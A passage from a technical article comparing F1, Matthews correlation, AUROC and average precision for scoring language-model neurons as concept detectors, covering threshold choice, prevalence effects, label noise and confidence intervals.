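At a prevalence of 0.1, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.75 improves F1 from 0.51 to 0.61 and MCC from 0.49 to 0.57. Hits fall from 84 to 60, but false alarms fall from 143 to 36, so precision rises from 0.37 to 0.62. With 900 negatives in the set, there are enough false alarms to have a large effect on both scores, so the best threshold for a rare concept is similar under either score. For a common concept, F1 barely changes over a range of thresholds in which MCC changes a lot.

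### Choosing the cut that maximizes F1

A common way to choose the threshold is to estimate the probability that each text has the concept, for example by logistic regression, then try many cuts on that probability and keep the one with the best score. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) credits this approach to Koyejo and colleagues, who proposed it in 2014 for F1 and a family of related measures. With a single neuron, estimating the probability is often unnecessary. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any quantity that ranks the examples in the same order as the true probability can reach the same best F1, so if the concept becomes steadily more likely as activation rises, one can try cuts on the raw activation instead.

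Where the best cut falls has a surprisingly simple answer. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, show that on a calibrated probability it is half the best achievable F1. (A probability is calibrated if, among the texts given a probability of 0.3, 30 percent really have the concept.)

F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of positives and firings. If a small group of texts has the same activation and a share p of them have the concept, firing on the group adds an average of 2p per text to the numerator and 1 per text to the denominator. A fraction rises when the ratio of the amounts added to its top and bottom exceeds its current value, so firing on the group raises F1 exactly when 2p is greater than F1. At the best threshold, firing on the borderline texts doesn't change F1, so p = F1/2 for those texts.

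For the simulated neuron, the odds of the concept at activation a are

p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) · e^(2(a − 1))

which turns a cut on the probability into a cut on the activation. At π = 0.1 the best F1 is 0.61, the best probability cut is 0.31, and the neuron should fire above 1.69. At π = 0.9 the best F1 is 0.96, the cut on the probability is 0.48, and the neuron should fire above −0.14. The numbers agree with those that Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, tabulate for two normal distributions at this distance, once one converts their thresholds to activations.

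The probability cut that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it never exceeds one half. It also depends on the other texts in the set. Lipton and colleagues consider a text with a probability of 0.1. In a batch where every other text has a lower probability, the F1-maximizing rule labels this text positive. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the cut is close to 1/3, so the rule labels the same text negative.

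When the neuron carries no information about the concept, the rule makes it fire on every text, however rare the concept is. Every text then has the same calibrated probability, π. The best available F1 is 2π/(1 + π), which comes from always firing, and the cut is half of that, π/(1 + π), which is less than π. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles and chose the cuts to maximize the average F1 over terms. Their model had little useful information about some rare terms, and it attached several of them, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The best F1 for "Platypus" was 0.0005.

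When the concept is common, tuning for F1 can also choose a poor threshold for a weak but informative neuron. If the simulated neuron's upper mean is lowered from 2 to 1 and π = 0.9, the best cut for F1 is about −1.8, where the neuron fires on 99.4 percent of all texts. F1 is then 0.948, against 0.947 for always firing. MCC is 0.13, half of the 0.26 that the neuron reaches at its best cut for MCC, near −0.12.

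### Choosing the cut that maximizes MCC

MCC has no rule quite as short, but the same argument works. Firing on one more text with probability p changes the covariance in proportion to p − π and changes q(1 − q), the variance of firing, in proportion to 1 − 2q. MCC divides the covariance by the square root of that variance, so at the best cut

(p − π) / (πr − πq) = (1 − 2q) / (2q(1 − q))

Solving for p gives

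p = (P₁ + P₀) / 2

where P₁ is the precision and P₀ is the share of silent texts that have the concept. In other words, the borderline text should lie halfway between the texts on which the neuron fires and those on which it doesn't. Holzmann and Klar state an equivalent condition in terms of recall, specificity and prevalence.

At π = 0.1, the simulated neuron has P₁ = 0.63 and P₀ = 0.04 at the best cut for MCC, so that cut is at a probability of 0.34, or an activation of 1.76. At π = 0.9, it is at a probability of 0.66, or an activation of 0.24. The best cut for MCC can therefore be above a probability of one half, unlike the best cut for F1. For an uninformative neuron, P₁ and P₀ both equal π, so every cut satisfies the condition. MCC is zero at every cut, so it doesn't favor one at which the neuron fires on everything.

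In practice, one tries every threshold and keeps the one with the best score. *Using Big Data to Enhance the Bosch Production Line Performance* (2017) does this with cross-validation predictions of which parts are faulty, and finds its best MCC, 0.227, at a probability threshold of 0.11, far below the usual 0.5.

Holzmann and Klar object to maximizing MCC when positives are rare. In a simulation whose two classes are exactly as far apart as the simulated neuron's, they lowered the prevalence from 0.3 to 0.01 and chose the best cut each time. Recall fell from 0.77 to 0.32, although the distributions of the two classes had not changed. F-scores with other weights on recall showed the same decline. Their remedy adds a constant d to the variance of firing,

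robust MCC = (r − f) · √( (d + π(1 − π)) / (d + q(1 − q)) )

so that a very low firing rate no longer makes the denominator tiny. With d = 0.1, the best recall at a prevalence of 0.01 was 0.70.

Whether this decline in recall is a fault depends on the purpose. A bank that wants to find defaulters has reason to dislike a rule that finds only a third of them. For a neuron, the risk is misreading low recall as a sign that the neuron represents only part of the concept. When the threshold is optimized, low recall may reflect only how rare the concept was in the probing set.

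### Logistic regression with balanced class weights

Many researchers fit the logistic regression with balanced class weights, a standard option that makes the two classes count equally however many examples each has. It multiplies each positive's fitting error by 1/(2π) and each negative's by 1/(2(1 − π)). The fitted odds are then the true odds times (1 − π)/π, so the default threshold of one half falls where the true odds equal π/(1 − π). The neuron therefore fires when its activation raises the probability of the concept above the base rate π.

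This is the best threshold for balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. In *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics*, Yan, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) note this result from earlier work. In general, it isn't the best threshold for F1 or MCC. For the simulated neuron, it lies at an activation of 1, halfway between the two means, at every prevalence. The best threshold for MCC is the same only on a balanced set.

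At π = 0.1, the balanced cut gives an F1 of 0.51 and an MCC of 0.49. Leaving the weights out moves the default cut to 2.10 and raises the scores to 0.57 and 0.55, so the weights, which are meant to help with imbalance, lower both scores here. At π = 0.01, the balanced cut gives 0.10 and 0.18, because the neuron fires on about 16 percent of all texts and only one firing in twenty is correct. At π = 0.9, its F1 of 0.91 is below the always-fire baseline. A stable cut has advantages for comparing sets with different class mixes, but the F1 and MCC it produces are lower than the best the neuron can reach, and much lower for rare concepts.

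### Firing above zero

Another option is to use a fixed threshold of zero and count the neuron as firing whenever its activation is positive. GELU's output is positive exactly when its input is positive, so this threshold comes from the model rather than the labelled texts. It can't overfit, but it is the same for every concept and isn't tailored to any of them. The simulated neuron fires on half of the texts that lack the concept, which works well at π = 0.9 (F1 0.96, MCC 0.56) but gives low scores at π = 0.1 (F1 0.30, MCC 0.29).

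Activations just above zero may contribute almost nothing to the model's output, so some authors set the threshold slightly higher. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) counted a neuron in GPT-2 Small as firing when its GELU output exceeded 0.1, then repeated the analysis of the last layer at other thresholds. At every threshold, one neuron fired mostly when seven others didn't. But the average firing rate of those seven neurons fell from 79 percent of tokens at a threshold of 0.01 to 23 percent at a threshold of 1. A conclusion about which neurons fire together can therefore hold across thresholds even when the firing rate, which both F1 and MCC depend on, changes by a factor of three.

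### Keeping the top share of activations

One can also fix the firing rate q instead of the activation threshold. The neuron then fires on the share α of examples where its activation is highest, such as the top 1 percent, so q = α. This makes neurons with very different activation scales comparable, but neither score can reach 1 when α differs from the prevalence of the concept.

With π and q fixed, only the share of hits can vary. Both scores rise in a straight line with it: F1 is 2 × hits/(π + q), and *The Dutch Draw* (2022) writes MCC in a form where the hits appear only in the numerator. The hits can't exceed the positives or the firings, so the best possible neuron has a share of hits equal to the smaller of π and q. For F1 this gives

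highest F1 = 2 · min(π, q) / (π + q)

For MCC, if the neuron fires less often than the concept occurs, the largest covariance is q − πq, and dividing by the two standard deviations leaves

highest MCC = √( q(1 − π) / (π(1 − q)) )

If the neuron fires more often than the concept occurs, π and q change places. Both ceilings are 1 only when π = q.

Suppose a concept occurs in 10 percent of the texts and the threshold is set so that the neuron fires on 1 percent of all texts (α = 0.01). Even if the neuron is never wrong when it fires, it misses nine tenths of the texts that contain the concept. Its F1 is then 0.02/0.11 = 0.18, and its MCC is √(0.009/0.099) = 0.30.

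| Prevalence, with α = 0.01 | Highest F1 | Highest MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The maximum F1 falls faster than the maximum MCC because, when q is much smaller than π, the maximum F1 is roughly proportional to q/π, while the maximum MCC is roughly proportional to the square root of q/π. Neither score allows a fair comparison between concepts here. A neuron that finds 40 percent of a concept with a prevalence of 0.01, and is right 40 percent of the time when it fires, scores 0.40 on F1 and 0.39 on MCC. Both scores are higher than those of the neuron for the more common concept, which is always right when it fires but rarely fires.

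Dividing each MCC by its ceiling looks like an easy repair. When q is below π, however, the quotient works out as

(precision − π) / (1 − π)

which is precision corrected for chance, with no trace of recall. The neuron that catches a tenth of its concept would get a perfect score. It is clearer to report precision at the chosen α and say so.

The same ceilings apply when another rule sets the firing rate. Balogh's seven neurons fire on an average of 79 percent of tokens at the lowest threshold and 23 percent at the highest. For a concept found in 10 percent of tokens, a neuron that fires on 79 percent of them can't exceed an F1 of 0.22 or an MCC of 0.17. At 23 percent, both ceilings are about 0.60.

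Here are the simulated neuron's scores under each rule, with F1 before MCC:

| Rule | π = 0.01 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize F1 | 0.32, 0.31 | 0.61, 0.57 | 0.96, 0.55 |
| Maximize MCC | 0.32, 0.31 | 0.61, 0.57 | 0.96, 0.57 |
| Balanced class weights | 0.10, 0.18 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.91, 0.49 |
| Above zero | 0.04, 0.09 | 0.30, 0.29 | 0.96, 0.56 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.32, 0.31 | 0.17, 0.29 | 0.02, 0.03 |

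For a neuron that separates the classes this well, it makes little difference whether the threshold is chosen to maximize F1 or Matthews correlation. The other rules can lower the scores much more. Setting α to the prevalence comes close to the best value of both scores here, with an F1 of 0.61 and a Matthews correlation of 0.57 for π = 0.1, but it requires knowing the prevalence.

### Both scores over all thresholds

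The MCC-F1 curve of Cao and colleagues plots a point for every threshold, with F1 on the horizontal axis and (MCC + 1)/2 on the vertical, so both axes run from 0 to 1. At a very high threshold, the curve starts near an F1 of 0 and a height of 1/2, which corresponds to an MCC of 0. At a very low threshold, it returns to that height at the always-fire baseline. A perfect detector would reach the top right corner.

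For the simulated neuron at π = 0.1, F1 and MCC rise together to about 0.61 and 0.57, then fall together until F1 is 0.18. At π = 0.9, both scores rise until F1 reaches 0.96, then MCC falls from 0.57 to 0 while F1 loses only about 0.01. A high F1 is therefore compatible with a wide range of thresholds and MCC values.

Cao and colleagues recommend the threshold whose point is closest to the top right corner. For the simulated neuron at π = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.2, close to the best one for MCC, because F1 hardly varies there. The rule is reasonable but somewhat arbitrary, since the rescaling halves every difference in MCC and leaves F1 unchanged.

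"The MCC-F1 curve: a performance evaluation technique for binary classification" also reduces the curve to a single number. The method splits the curve at the recommended threshold and divides each side into bands of equal height. It averages the distance to the corner where both scores are perfect, first within each band and then across the bands, divides by √2, and subtracts the result from 1. The bands keep a stretch with many points from dominating the average. But the number still depends on the class balance. For one of the paper's simulated classifiers, it rose from 0.34 to 0.59 as positives went from one example in eleven to ten in eleven, although the distribution of scores within each class stayed the same.

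### AUROC and average precision

AUROC and average precision don't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random text with the concept activates the neuron more than a random text without it. Some studies of neurons report AUROC instead of F1. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each threshold, weighted by the recall gained there.

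AUROC and average precision use the whole ordering of the texts, most of which a single threshold discards. Neither requires a threshold, so a badly chosen default can't affect them. AUROC also has the advantage of not depending on prevalence. For the simulated neuron, it is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, on every probing set. An unrelated neuron gets 0.5, and a neuron that the concept switches off gets less. Average precision depends on the prevalence π and is about π for an unrelated neuron.

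| Prevalence | AUROC | Average precision | Best F1 | Best MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

In the bottom row, no threshold gives an F1 above 0.32, even though the AUROC is 0.92. A false positive rate of 0.05 is small on a ROC curve, but with 99 negatives to every positive, it means about five false alarms for each text that has the concept. The high AUROC shows that the neuron ranks texts well, but not that most of its firings may be wrong. The Bosch example is a milder case, with an AUROC of 0.718 and a best MCC of 0.227.

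Holzmann and Klar found the same contrast in real data on credit defaults. In their test set, 6.7 percent of borrowers had defaulted. When they kept only a fifth of the defaulters, that share fell to 1.4 percent. The ROC curve of a gradient boosting classifier (a method that combines many small decision trees) hardly changed, but the classifier's best MCC fell from 0.41 to 0.14.

Average precision accounts for such false alarms, but it has other weaknesses. Cao and colleagues simulated two classifiers on datasets with different proportions of positives and negatives. Classifier A gave 30 percent of the positives very high scores and barely separated the rest from the negatives. Classifier B gave all the positives moderately higher scores than the negatives.

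| Positives in the set | AUROC, A | AUROC, B | Average precision, A | Average precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 in 11 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Their figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates. When positives are rare, average precision favors A because it ranks 30 percent of them cleanly at the top, but the score doesn't show that the other 70 percent are nearly lost among the negatives. If A were a neuron, it might represent a fragment of the concept. AUROC favors B, which is better at ranking a random positive above a random negative but has few thresholds at which most of its firings would be right. When positives are common, average precision doesn't distinguish A from B, and the value of 0.96 is only modestly above the 0.91 that an unrelated classifier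 would get.

Cao and colleagues conclude that their own summary is more informative than either area. It separates the classifiers when positives are common, with scores of 0.59 for B and 0.46 for A. When positives are rare, the scores barely differ, at 0.35 for B and 0.34 for A.

Because average precision depends on the mix in the probing set, a researcher who assembled that set has partly chosen the result. Holzmann and Klar suggest starting with the ROC curve and then recomputing precision for the prevalences one expects in use, from

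precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This works at every threshold and needs no new data, provided that r and f carry over to the new mix.

### Why the test data must not set the cut

A threshold chosen to maximize a score on a set of texts partly fits chance features of those texts, so reporting the score on the same texts overstates the probe's performance. Holzmann and Klar measured this effect for MCC at a prevalence of 0.025, choosing the best threshold in each of 1,000 simulated samples and recording the MCC on that same sample. The average MCC was 0.525 with 500 examples, about 12 of them positive, then fell to 0.464 with 2,000 and settled at 0.418 with 128,000. The classes were the same at every sample size, so about 0.11 of the first figure came from fitting to the sample.

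F1 has its own problem when the threshold is fitted to a rare label. Lipton and colleagues consider a score that carries no information about such a label. The best threshold then makes the classifier fire on everything, which gives an F1 close to zero. But a threshold so high that the classifier fires only once can give a higher F1 on the training data if that one firing is correct. At a prevalence of 0.001, this can happen until the training set has about a million examples. In their simulations with a million examples each, the fitted thresholds went from firing on nearly everything to firing on almost nothing as the label became rarer. Neither kind of threshold helps detect the label, but the high one makes the classifier look precise until it is tested on new data.

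When each of thousands of neurons gets its own best threshold, chance probably inflates the top neuron's score twice, through the choice of threshold and the choice of neuron. Researchers usually fit any regression on one part of the data, choose the neuron and threshold on a second, and compute the reported scores on a third. *Optimizing F-measure* shows that a threshold fitted for F1 approaches the best one as the fitting data grow, so the loss on new texts shrinks, but a few dozen positive examples are too few to rely on this.

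The data used to choose the threshold should also have the same class balance as the data on which the scores will be reported. On a balanced set, the simulated neuron's MCC is highest at an activation threshold of 1. When one text in a hundred has the concept, that threshold gives an MCC of 0.18, while a threshold of 2.5 gives 0.31. If only a balanced set is available, one can measure r and f on it at each threshold, compute the scores they imply at the target prevalence, and use those scores to choose the threshold.

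## Comparisons of the two scores on enumerated, simulated and benchmark data

Most published comparisons of F1 and MCC come from bioinformatics and general machine learning, and the ones below concern classifiers, not neurons. They also apply to neurons because a neuron with a firing threshold produces the same table of four counts. Chicco and Jurman, whose 2020 paper is the usual starting point, recommend MCC over F1 for all binary classification.

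### Every table possible with 500 examples

Chicco and Jurman computed both scores for all 21,084,251 ways to divide 500 examples among true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, and plotted one score against the other. At any given F1, MCC ranges from roughly F1 − 1 to roughly F1, so an F1 of 0.9 can go with an MCC anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9.

Over all the tables, the correlation between the two scores is 0.78. It hardly depends on the size of the dataset: it is 0.74 for 10 examples and 0.78 for 1,000. Most of the disagreement comes from true negatives. Among the 63,001 tables with equal numbers of true positives and true negatives, the correlation is 0.95.

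A high MCC guarantees a high F1, though the reverse isn't true. MCC can never exceed the square root of intersection-over-union, so an MCC of 0.9 requires an F1 of at least 0.895.

The correlation of 0.78 describes how the two formulas relate over these tables, and it doesn't predict how often the scores would disagree on real neurons tested on a rare concept. Counting each table once treats all values of recall and the false positive rate as equally likely, so about half of the tables describe detectors that are worse than chance. It also favors balanced data. Only 3 percent of the tables have a prevalence of 10 percent or less, and only 0.05 percent have a prevalence of 1 percent or less.

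### Six cases chosen to show the disagreement

Chicco and Jurman then constructed six hypothetical results for a medical classifier, each with about 100 patients. The table below adds an always-fire baseline to their figures.

| Case | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | Always-fire F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| A2 | 5 | 70 | 6 | 19 | 0.12 | 0.86 | −0.24 |
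| B1 | 47 | 3 | 45 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| B2 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 46 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| C1 | 9 | 1 | 89 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | −0.19 |
| C2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 88 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

In A1, the classifier finds 90 of 91 sick patients but also calls all 9 healthy people sick. F1 is 0.95 and MCC is −0.03. In B1, with 50 sick and 50 healthy people, it calls 45 of the healthy people sick, and F1 is 0.66 and MCC is 0.07. Chicco and Jurman count F1 as misleading in these two cases and informative in the other four. They base their argument on MCC being low in all six. A classifier gets a high MCC only if it classifies most of the positives and most of the negatives correctly, whatever the ratio of positives to negatives.

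They chose the cases to show this difference, and they call a classifier poor whenever it does badly on either class. That standard weights the two classes equally, so it was bound to favor MCC. Someone who only wanted to find sick patients might be content with A1.

The baseline column further weakens the criticism of F1. In both A1 and B1, F1 is slightly below the score for calling everyone sick (0.947 against 0.953 in A1), so a reader who knew the baseline wouldn't have taken either result for a success. However, comparing F1 with its baseline doesn't fully replace MCC, because F1 is also far below the baseline in B2, where the classifier's predictions carry some information.

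Their example with real data used gene activity in colon tissue from 62 people, 40 of them with cancer. They trained five kinds of classifier on random parts of the data, tested them on the rest and averaged ten runs. Gradient boosting had the highest MCC (0.55, with an F1 of 0.81), but k-nearest neighbors, which classifies each case by the most similar training cases, had the highest F1 (0.87, with an MCC of 0.48). K-nearest neighbors recognised 92 percent of the cancers but only 52 percent of the healthy samples, while gradient boosting recognised 85 and 69 percent.

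These averages do show the reversal, but each test set held only about 12 people, about four of them healthy. A year later, two of the same researchers and a third repeated this kind of test on the same data. The support vector machine's MCC rose from 0.29, the lowest in the first test, to 0.42, while that of k-nearest neighbors fell from 0.48 to 0.42. With so few healthy people in each test set, the order of the classifiers under either score could easily be due to chance.

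### MCC against informedness and balanced accuracy

That later paper, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021), compares MCC with informedness, r − f, and with balanced accuracy, which is informedness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Informedness and balanced accuracy both treat the two classes alike, so the objection to F1 doesn't apply to them.

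Recall and the false positive rate don't measure how trustworthy the predictions are. Chicco and colleagues pair informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate, with markedness, which is precision plus the share of "no" answers that are right, minus 1. MCC is the geometric mean of the two, with their common sign. A high MCC therefore needs high recall, a low false positive rate, high precision and a high share of right "no" answers. High informedness guarantees the first two and at least one of the others, while a high F1 guarantees only high recall and precision.

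Three of their constructed cases show how far the measures can separate. The F1 values follow from their counts.

| Case | Prevalence | r | f | r − f | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC1 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| UC2 | 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| UC3 | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

In UC1, the detector separates the classes very well, but the concept is so rare that 98 percent of its firings are wrong. In UC2, the detector is nearly always wrong when it does not fire. The UC3 detector almost always fires, and its MCC of 0.30 comes from correctly rejecting one of 11 negatives. Correctly rejecting two would have given 0.43. MCC can therefore be low when informedness is very high and middling when informedness is very low.

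Chicco and colleagues recommend MCC as the default but list three exceptions where informedness is better: when the prevalence in the test set is arbitrary, when the classifiers come from different datasets, and when the aim is to measure distance from random guessing. For the third, they simulated students who copy a known share of the answers in a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. Informedness always matched the share copied, but MCC deviated from it when the share of "yes" answers given differed from the share of questions whose correct answer was "yes".

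In a simple example of the second exception, classifier A has a recall and a specificity of 0.7 on a balanced set, and classifier B has 0.8 for both on a set with 5 percent positives. B is better on both rates, but A has the higher MCC, 0.4 compared with 0.3. B would have scored 0.6 on the balanced set. This matters for neurons because the researcher often decides how many examples with the concept go into a probing set, and different concepts are usually probed with different sets.

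Despite the paper's title, Chicco and colleagues accept that F1 can be the more relevant score if positives matter more than negatives.

### Label noise and benchmark data

Gaudreault and Branco (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Performance Assessment for Imbalanced Classification*, tested how the choice of metric changes the evaluation of a classifier and how class imbalance and noise affect the metrics. They recommend reporting several different kinds of metrics. Among similar metrics, they prefer MCC and the area under the precision-recall curve, the latter computed with Davis's interpolation method. When the labels are likely to contain errors, they advise against using F1 or the geometric mean of recall and specificity.

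Wrong labels are a practical concern for neurons, since automatic taggers often supply the labels. But the average drop in score that these errors cause doesn't justify the advice against F1. Suppose a neuron detects a concept perfectly, 100 of 1,000 texts have the concept, and a random 5 percent of the labels in each class are wrong. The neuron's F1 drops from 1 to 0.79 and its MCC to 0.78. If 900 texts have the concept, F1 drops only to 0.97 and MCC again to 0.78. The advice would need a different reason, such as noise changing the order of classifiers, or F1 staying high when the labels are bad.

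Work from 2025 and 2026 repeats the case for MCC more than it tests MCC against F1. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) trained random forests on two imbalanced datasets, one on credit-card defaults and one on bank marketing. Accuracy was 0.82 and 0.90, while MCC was 0.39 and 0.45. This is good evidence against using accuracy, a point F1's defenders don't dispute. In a separate test on breast cancer, F1 averaged 0.953 although recall fell to 0.929 in one of five folds. Liu and colleagues argue that F1 partly hides the missed cancers and suggest a version that gives recall more weight. That version averaged 0.950, so it hides them about as much, and reporting recall itself would have been more useful.

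In *Weighted MCC*, Cortez and Krishnamoorthy (2025) let each example have its own weight, so that errors on important examples count for more. They prove that small changes in the weights change the binary score only slightly. Their experiments compare weighted scores with unweighted ones, so the results don't help in choosing between F1 and MCC.

### Published criticisms of both scores

Zhu's *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) is the bluntest criticism of MCC. It disputes the common view that MCC is suitable for classes of very different sizes, and reports that the score "deteriorates seriously" under imbalance. The UC1 case of Chicco and colleagues in effect answers this criticism, though it isn't presented as an answer. The detector in that case has excellent recall and specificity but an MCC of only 0.14. Because 98 percent of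 its firings are wrong, a score that describes its predictions on that dataset should be low. Zhu's criticism is fair if the score is meant to describe the detector independently of the data, but it doesn't support using F1 instead, which falls to 0.04 in the same case.

Holzmann and Klar's results support a more precise objection, which applies to both scores. When they chose the best threshold for increasingly rare positives, recall fell. They trace the decline to the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which is how many times more common an observation must be among positives than among negatives before the classifier labels it positive. For the best MCC, this ratio rose from 1.7 to 19.7 as prevalence fell from 0.3 to 0.01. They didn't test F1 itself, but its best probability threshold is half the best F1, which gives a ratio of about 19 at a prevalence of 0.01, so the two scores are almost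 equally strict. Versions of the F-score that favor recall or precision also became stricter, with recall falling to 0.43 and 0.18 respectively.

The robust MCC avoids most of this decline, but it can favor a classifier with lower precision. At a prevalence of 0.01, the classifier with the highest robust MCC (d = 0.1) gives about ten false alarms for every hit. The classifier with the highest ordinary MCC finds fewer than half as many positives, but about a third of its positive predictions are correct. This second classifier is easier to interpret if we want to know what a neuron's firing indicates.

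Holzmann and Klar also object to comparing metrics on fixed tables of counts, as Chicco and Jurman do in their six cases, because each metric has its own best threshold and so leads to a different table. In one example with 3,000 positives and 7,000 negatives, they apply three probability thresholds to the same logistic regression.

| Cut | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
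| 0.244 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 0.436 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 0.636 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

They compare MCC with the weighted F-scores, each of which is highest for a different row. Plain F1, calculated here from their counts, is highest for the same row as MCC, but it is higher for the low cut than for the high one, while MCC is equal for the two. The objection is strong when the researcher can choose the threshold, but weaker once someone has fixed a threshold for every neuron and has to rank the resulting tables.

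F1 has critics of its own. Hand and Christen, writing in 2018 about software that matches records of the same person, rewrote it as an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = w · recall + (1 − w) · precision, where w = π / (π + q)

The weight that F1 gives to recall depends on the neuron's firing rate, q. For a concept with a prevalence of 0.1, the weight is 0.91 for a neuron that fires on 1 percent of texts and 0.17 for one that fires on half of them. A search that ranks neurons for the same concept by F1 therefore weights recall differently for neurons with different firing rates.

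Avela (2024), in *On Fβ-score and Cost-Consistency in Evaluation of Imbalanced Classification*, makes a related point about costs. Suppose a miss costs c times as much as a false alarm. A sensible score should then rise exactly when the total cost falls. Informedness does so when c equals the number of negatives per positive. F1 never does, for any c. Keeping F1 constant in its formula shows why: avoiding one miss makes up for

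(2 − F1) / F1

extra false alarms. The rate is 3 at an F1 of 0.5 and 1.2 at an F1 of 0.9, so misses become relatively cheaper as the detector improves. Avela doesn't examine MCC, but it fails too, since its own rate of exchange shifts with the firing rate.

These criticisms do not refute the narrower case for F1. Itaya and colleagues list its advantage as being suited to problems where true negatives are relatively unimportant, and Chicco and colleagues concede much the same. This advantage matters less than it seems for rare concepts, because MCC then barely depends on true negatives either.

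### Sampling error in one score

If the classifier in case A1 had recognised one of the nine healthy people, F1 would have risen from 0.947 to 0.952 and MCC from −0.03 to 0.20. MCC needs an error margin when one example can change it this much, a point that Chicco and Jurman don't make.

Itaya and colleagues derive one for MCC. The four shares in the table of outcomes vary from sample to sample in a known way, and for a large sample their errors are close to normal. The delta method treats the score as a straight-line function of those errors, which turns their variances into a variance for MCC. If M stands for MCC and n for the number of examples, the variance works out as V/n, with

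V = 1 − M² + M(1 + M²/2) · AB − ¾M² · (A² + B²)

A = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)), B = (1 − 2q) / √(q(1 − q))

For an unrelated neuron, M is 0 and V is 1, which gives the standard error of 1/√n from earlier. A and B measure imbalance in the labels and in the firing, and are zero when both are balanced.

MCC can't exceed 1, so errors in estimates of a high MCC are skewed. In tests by Itaya and colleagues, the better method for computing confidence intervals first stretches the scale by applying Fisher's transformation, z = ½ · ln((1 + M)/(1 − M)), to the estimated MCC, M. It then computes the interval on the new scale and converts the ends back. In simulations with a true MCC of 0.8, a prevalence of 0.1 and 50 examples, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 94 percent of the time with the transformation and 86 percent without it.

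The textbook variance of z for an ordinary correlation, 1/(n − 3), assumes normally distributed variables. For the same MCC of 0.8, intervals based on this variance contained the true value only 58 percent of the time, even with 10,000 examples. More data don't help, because the assumed variance is wrong at every sample size.

For the French neuron on 1,000 texts, the MCC is 0.52, with a transformed interval of 0.45 to 0.58. An interval for F1 is easier to compute because F1 can be calculated from intersection-over-union, which is the share of true positives among the 900 texts that are not true negatives. The F1 interval is 0.90 to 0.93. It is much narrower partly because F1 depends little on the 200 non-French texts, where the neuron's behavior is least certain.

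For a rare concept, the number of positives limits how precisely both scores can be estimated. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts have the concept, and a neuron fires on 10 of these and on 10 others. F1 is 0.50 and MCC is 0.49, each with a standard error of about 0.10. Adding 9,000 texts that lack the concept, and on which the neuron does not fire, leaves both standard errors at about 0.10, because the uncertainty comes mainly from estimating recall on 20 texts and extra negatives contain no information about recall. With 200 positives and the same rates, the standard errors would fall to 0.03.

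The bootstrap is an alternative that gives an interval for either score without a formula. One draws n texts at random from the held-out set, with replacement, keeping each text's label with the neuron's output, and computes the score on the draw. After repeating this a thousand or more times, one takes the middle 95 percent of the scores as the interval. If the examples are tokens, one should draw whole documents, since neighboring tokens aren't independent.

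The bootstrap fails when a cell of the confusion matrix is empty, because it can only redraw examples that were already collected. A1 has no true negatives, so no resample can have a positive MCC, although one negative classified correctly would have given 0.20. Similarly, if a neuron detects none of a handful of positives, no resample can have recall above zero.

Comparing two neurons on the same texts requires an interval for the difference between their scores, because both neurons may fail on the same difficult texts. The bootstrap accounts for this if both scores are computed on the same resampled texts. Itaya and colleagues give formulas for such an interval for MCC and apply them to programs that identify enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of genes. A 2021 paper had claimed that its program outperformed earlier ones on 200 enhancers and 200 other sequences. When Itaya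 and colleagues compared it with one earlier program, EnhancerPred, the interval included zero under every assumption they tried about how often the two programs made the same errors.

### The best of many unrelated neurons

A confidence interval for one neuron's score is valid only if someone chose the neuron before looking at the scores, but a search chooses the neuron because its score is high. With 200 examples, an unrelated neuron's MCC has a standard error of 1/√200, or about 0.07. The largest of 4,096 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.6 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 4,096 independent, unrelated neurons typically reaches an MCC of about 0.25.

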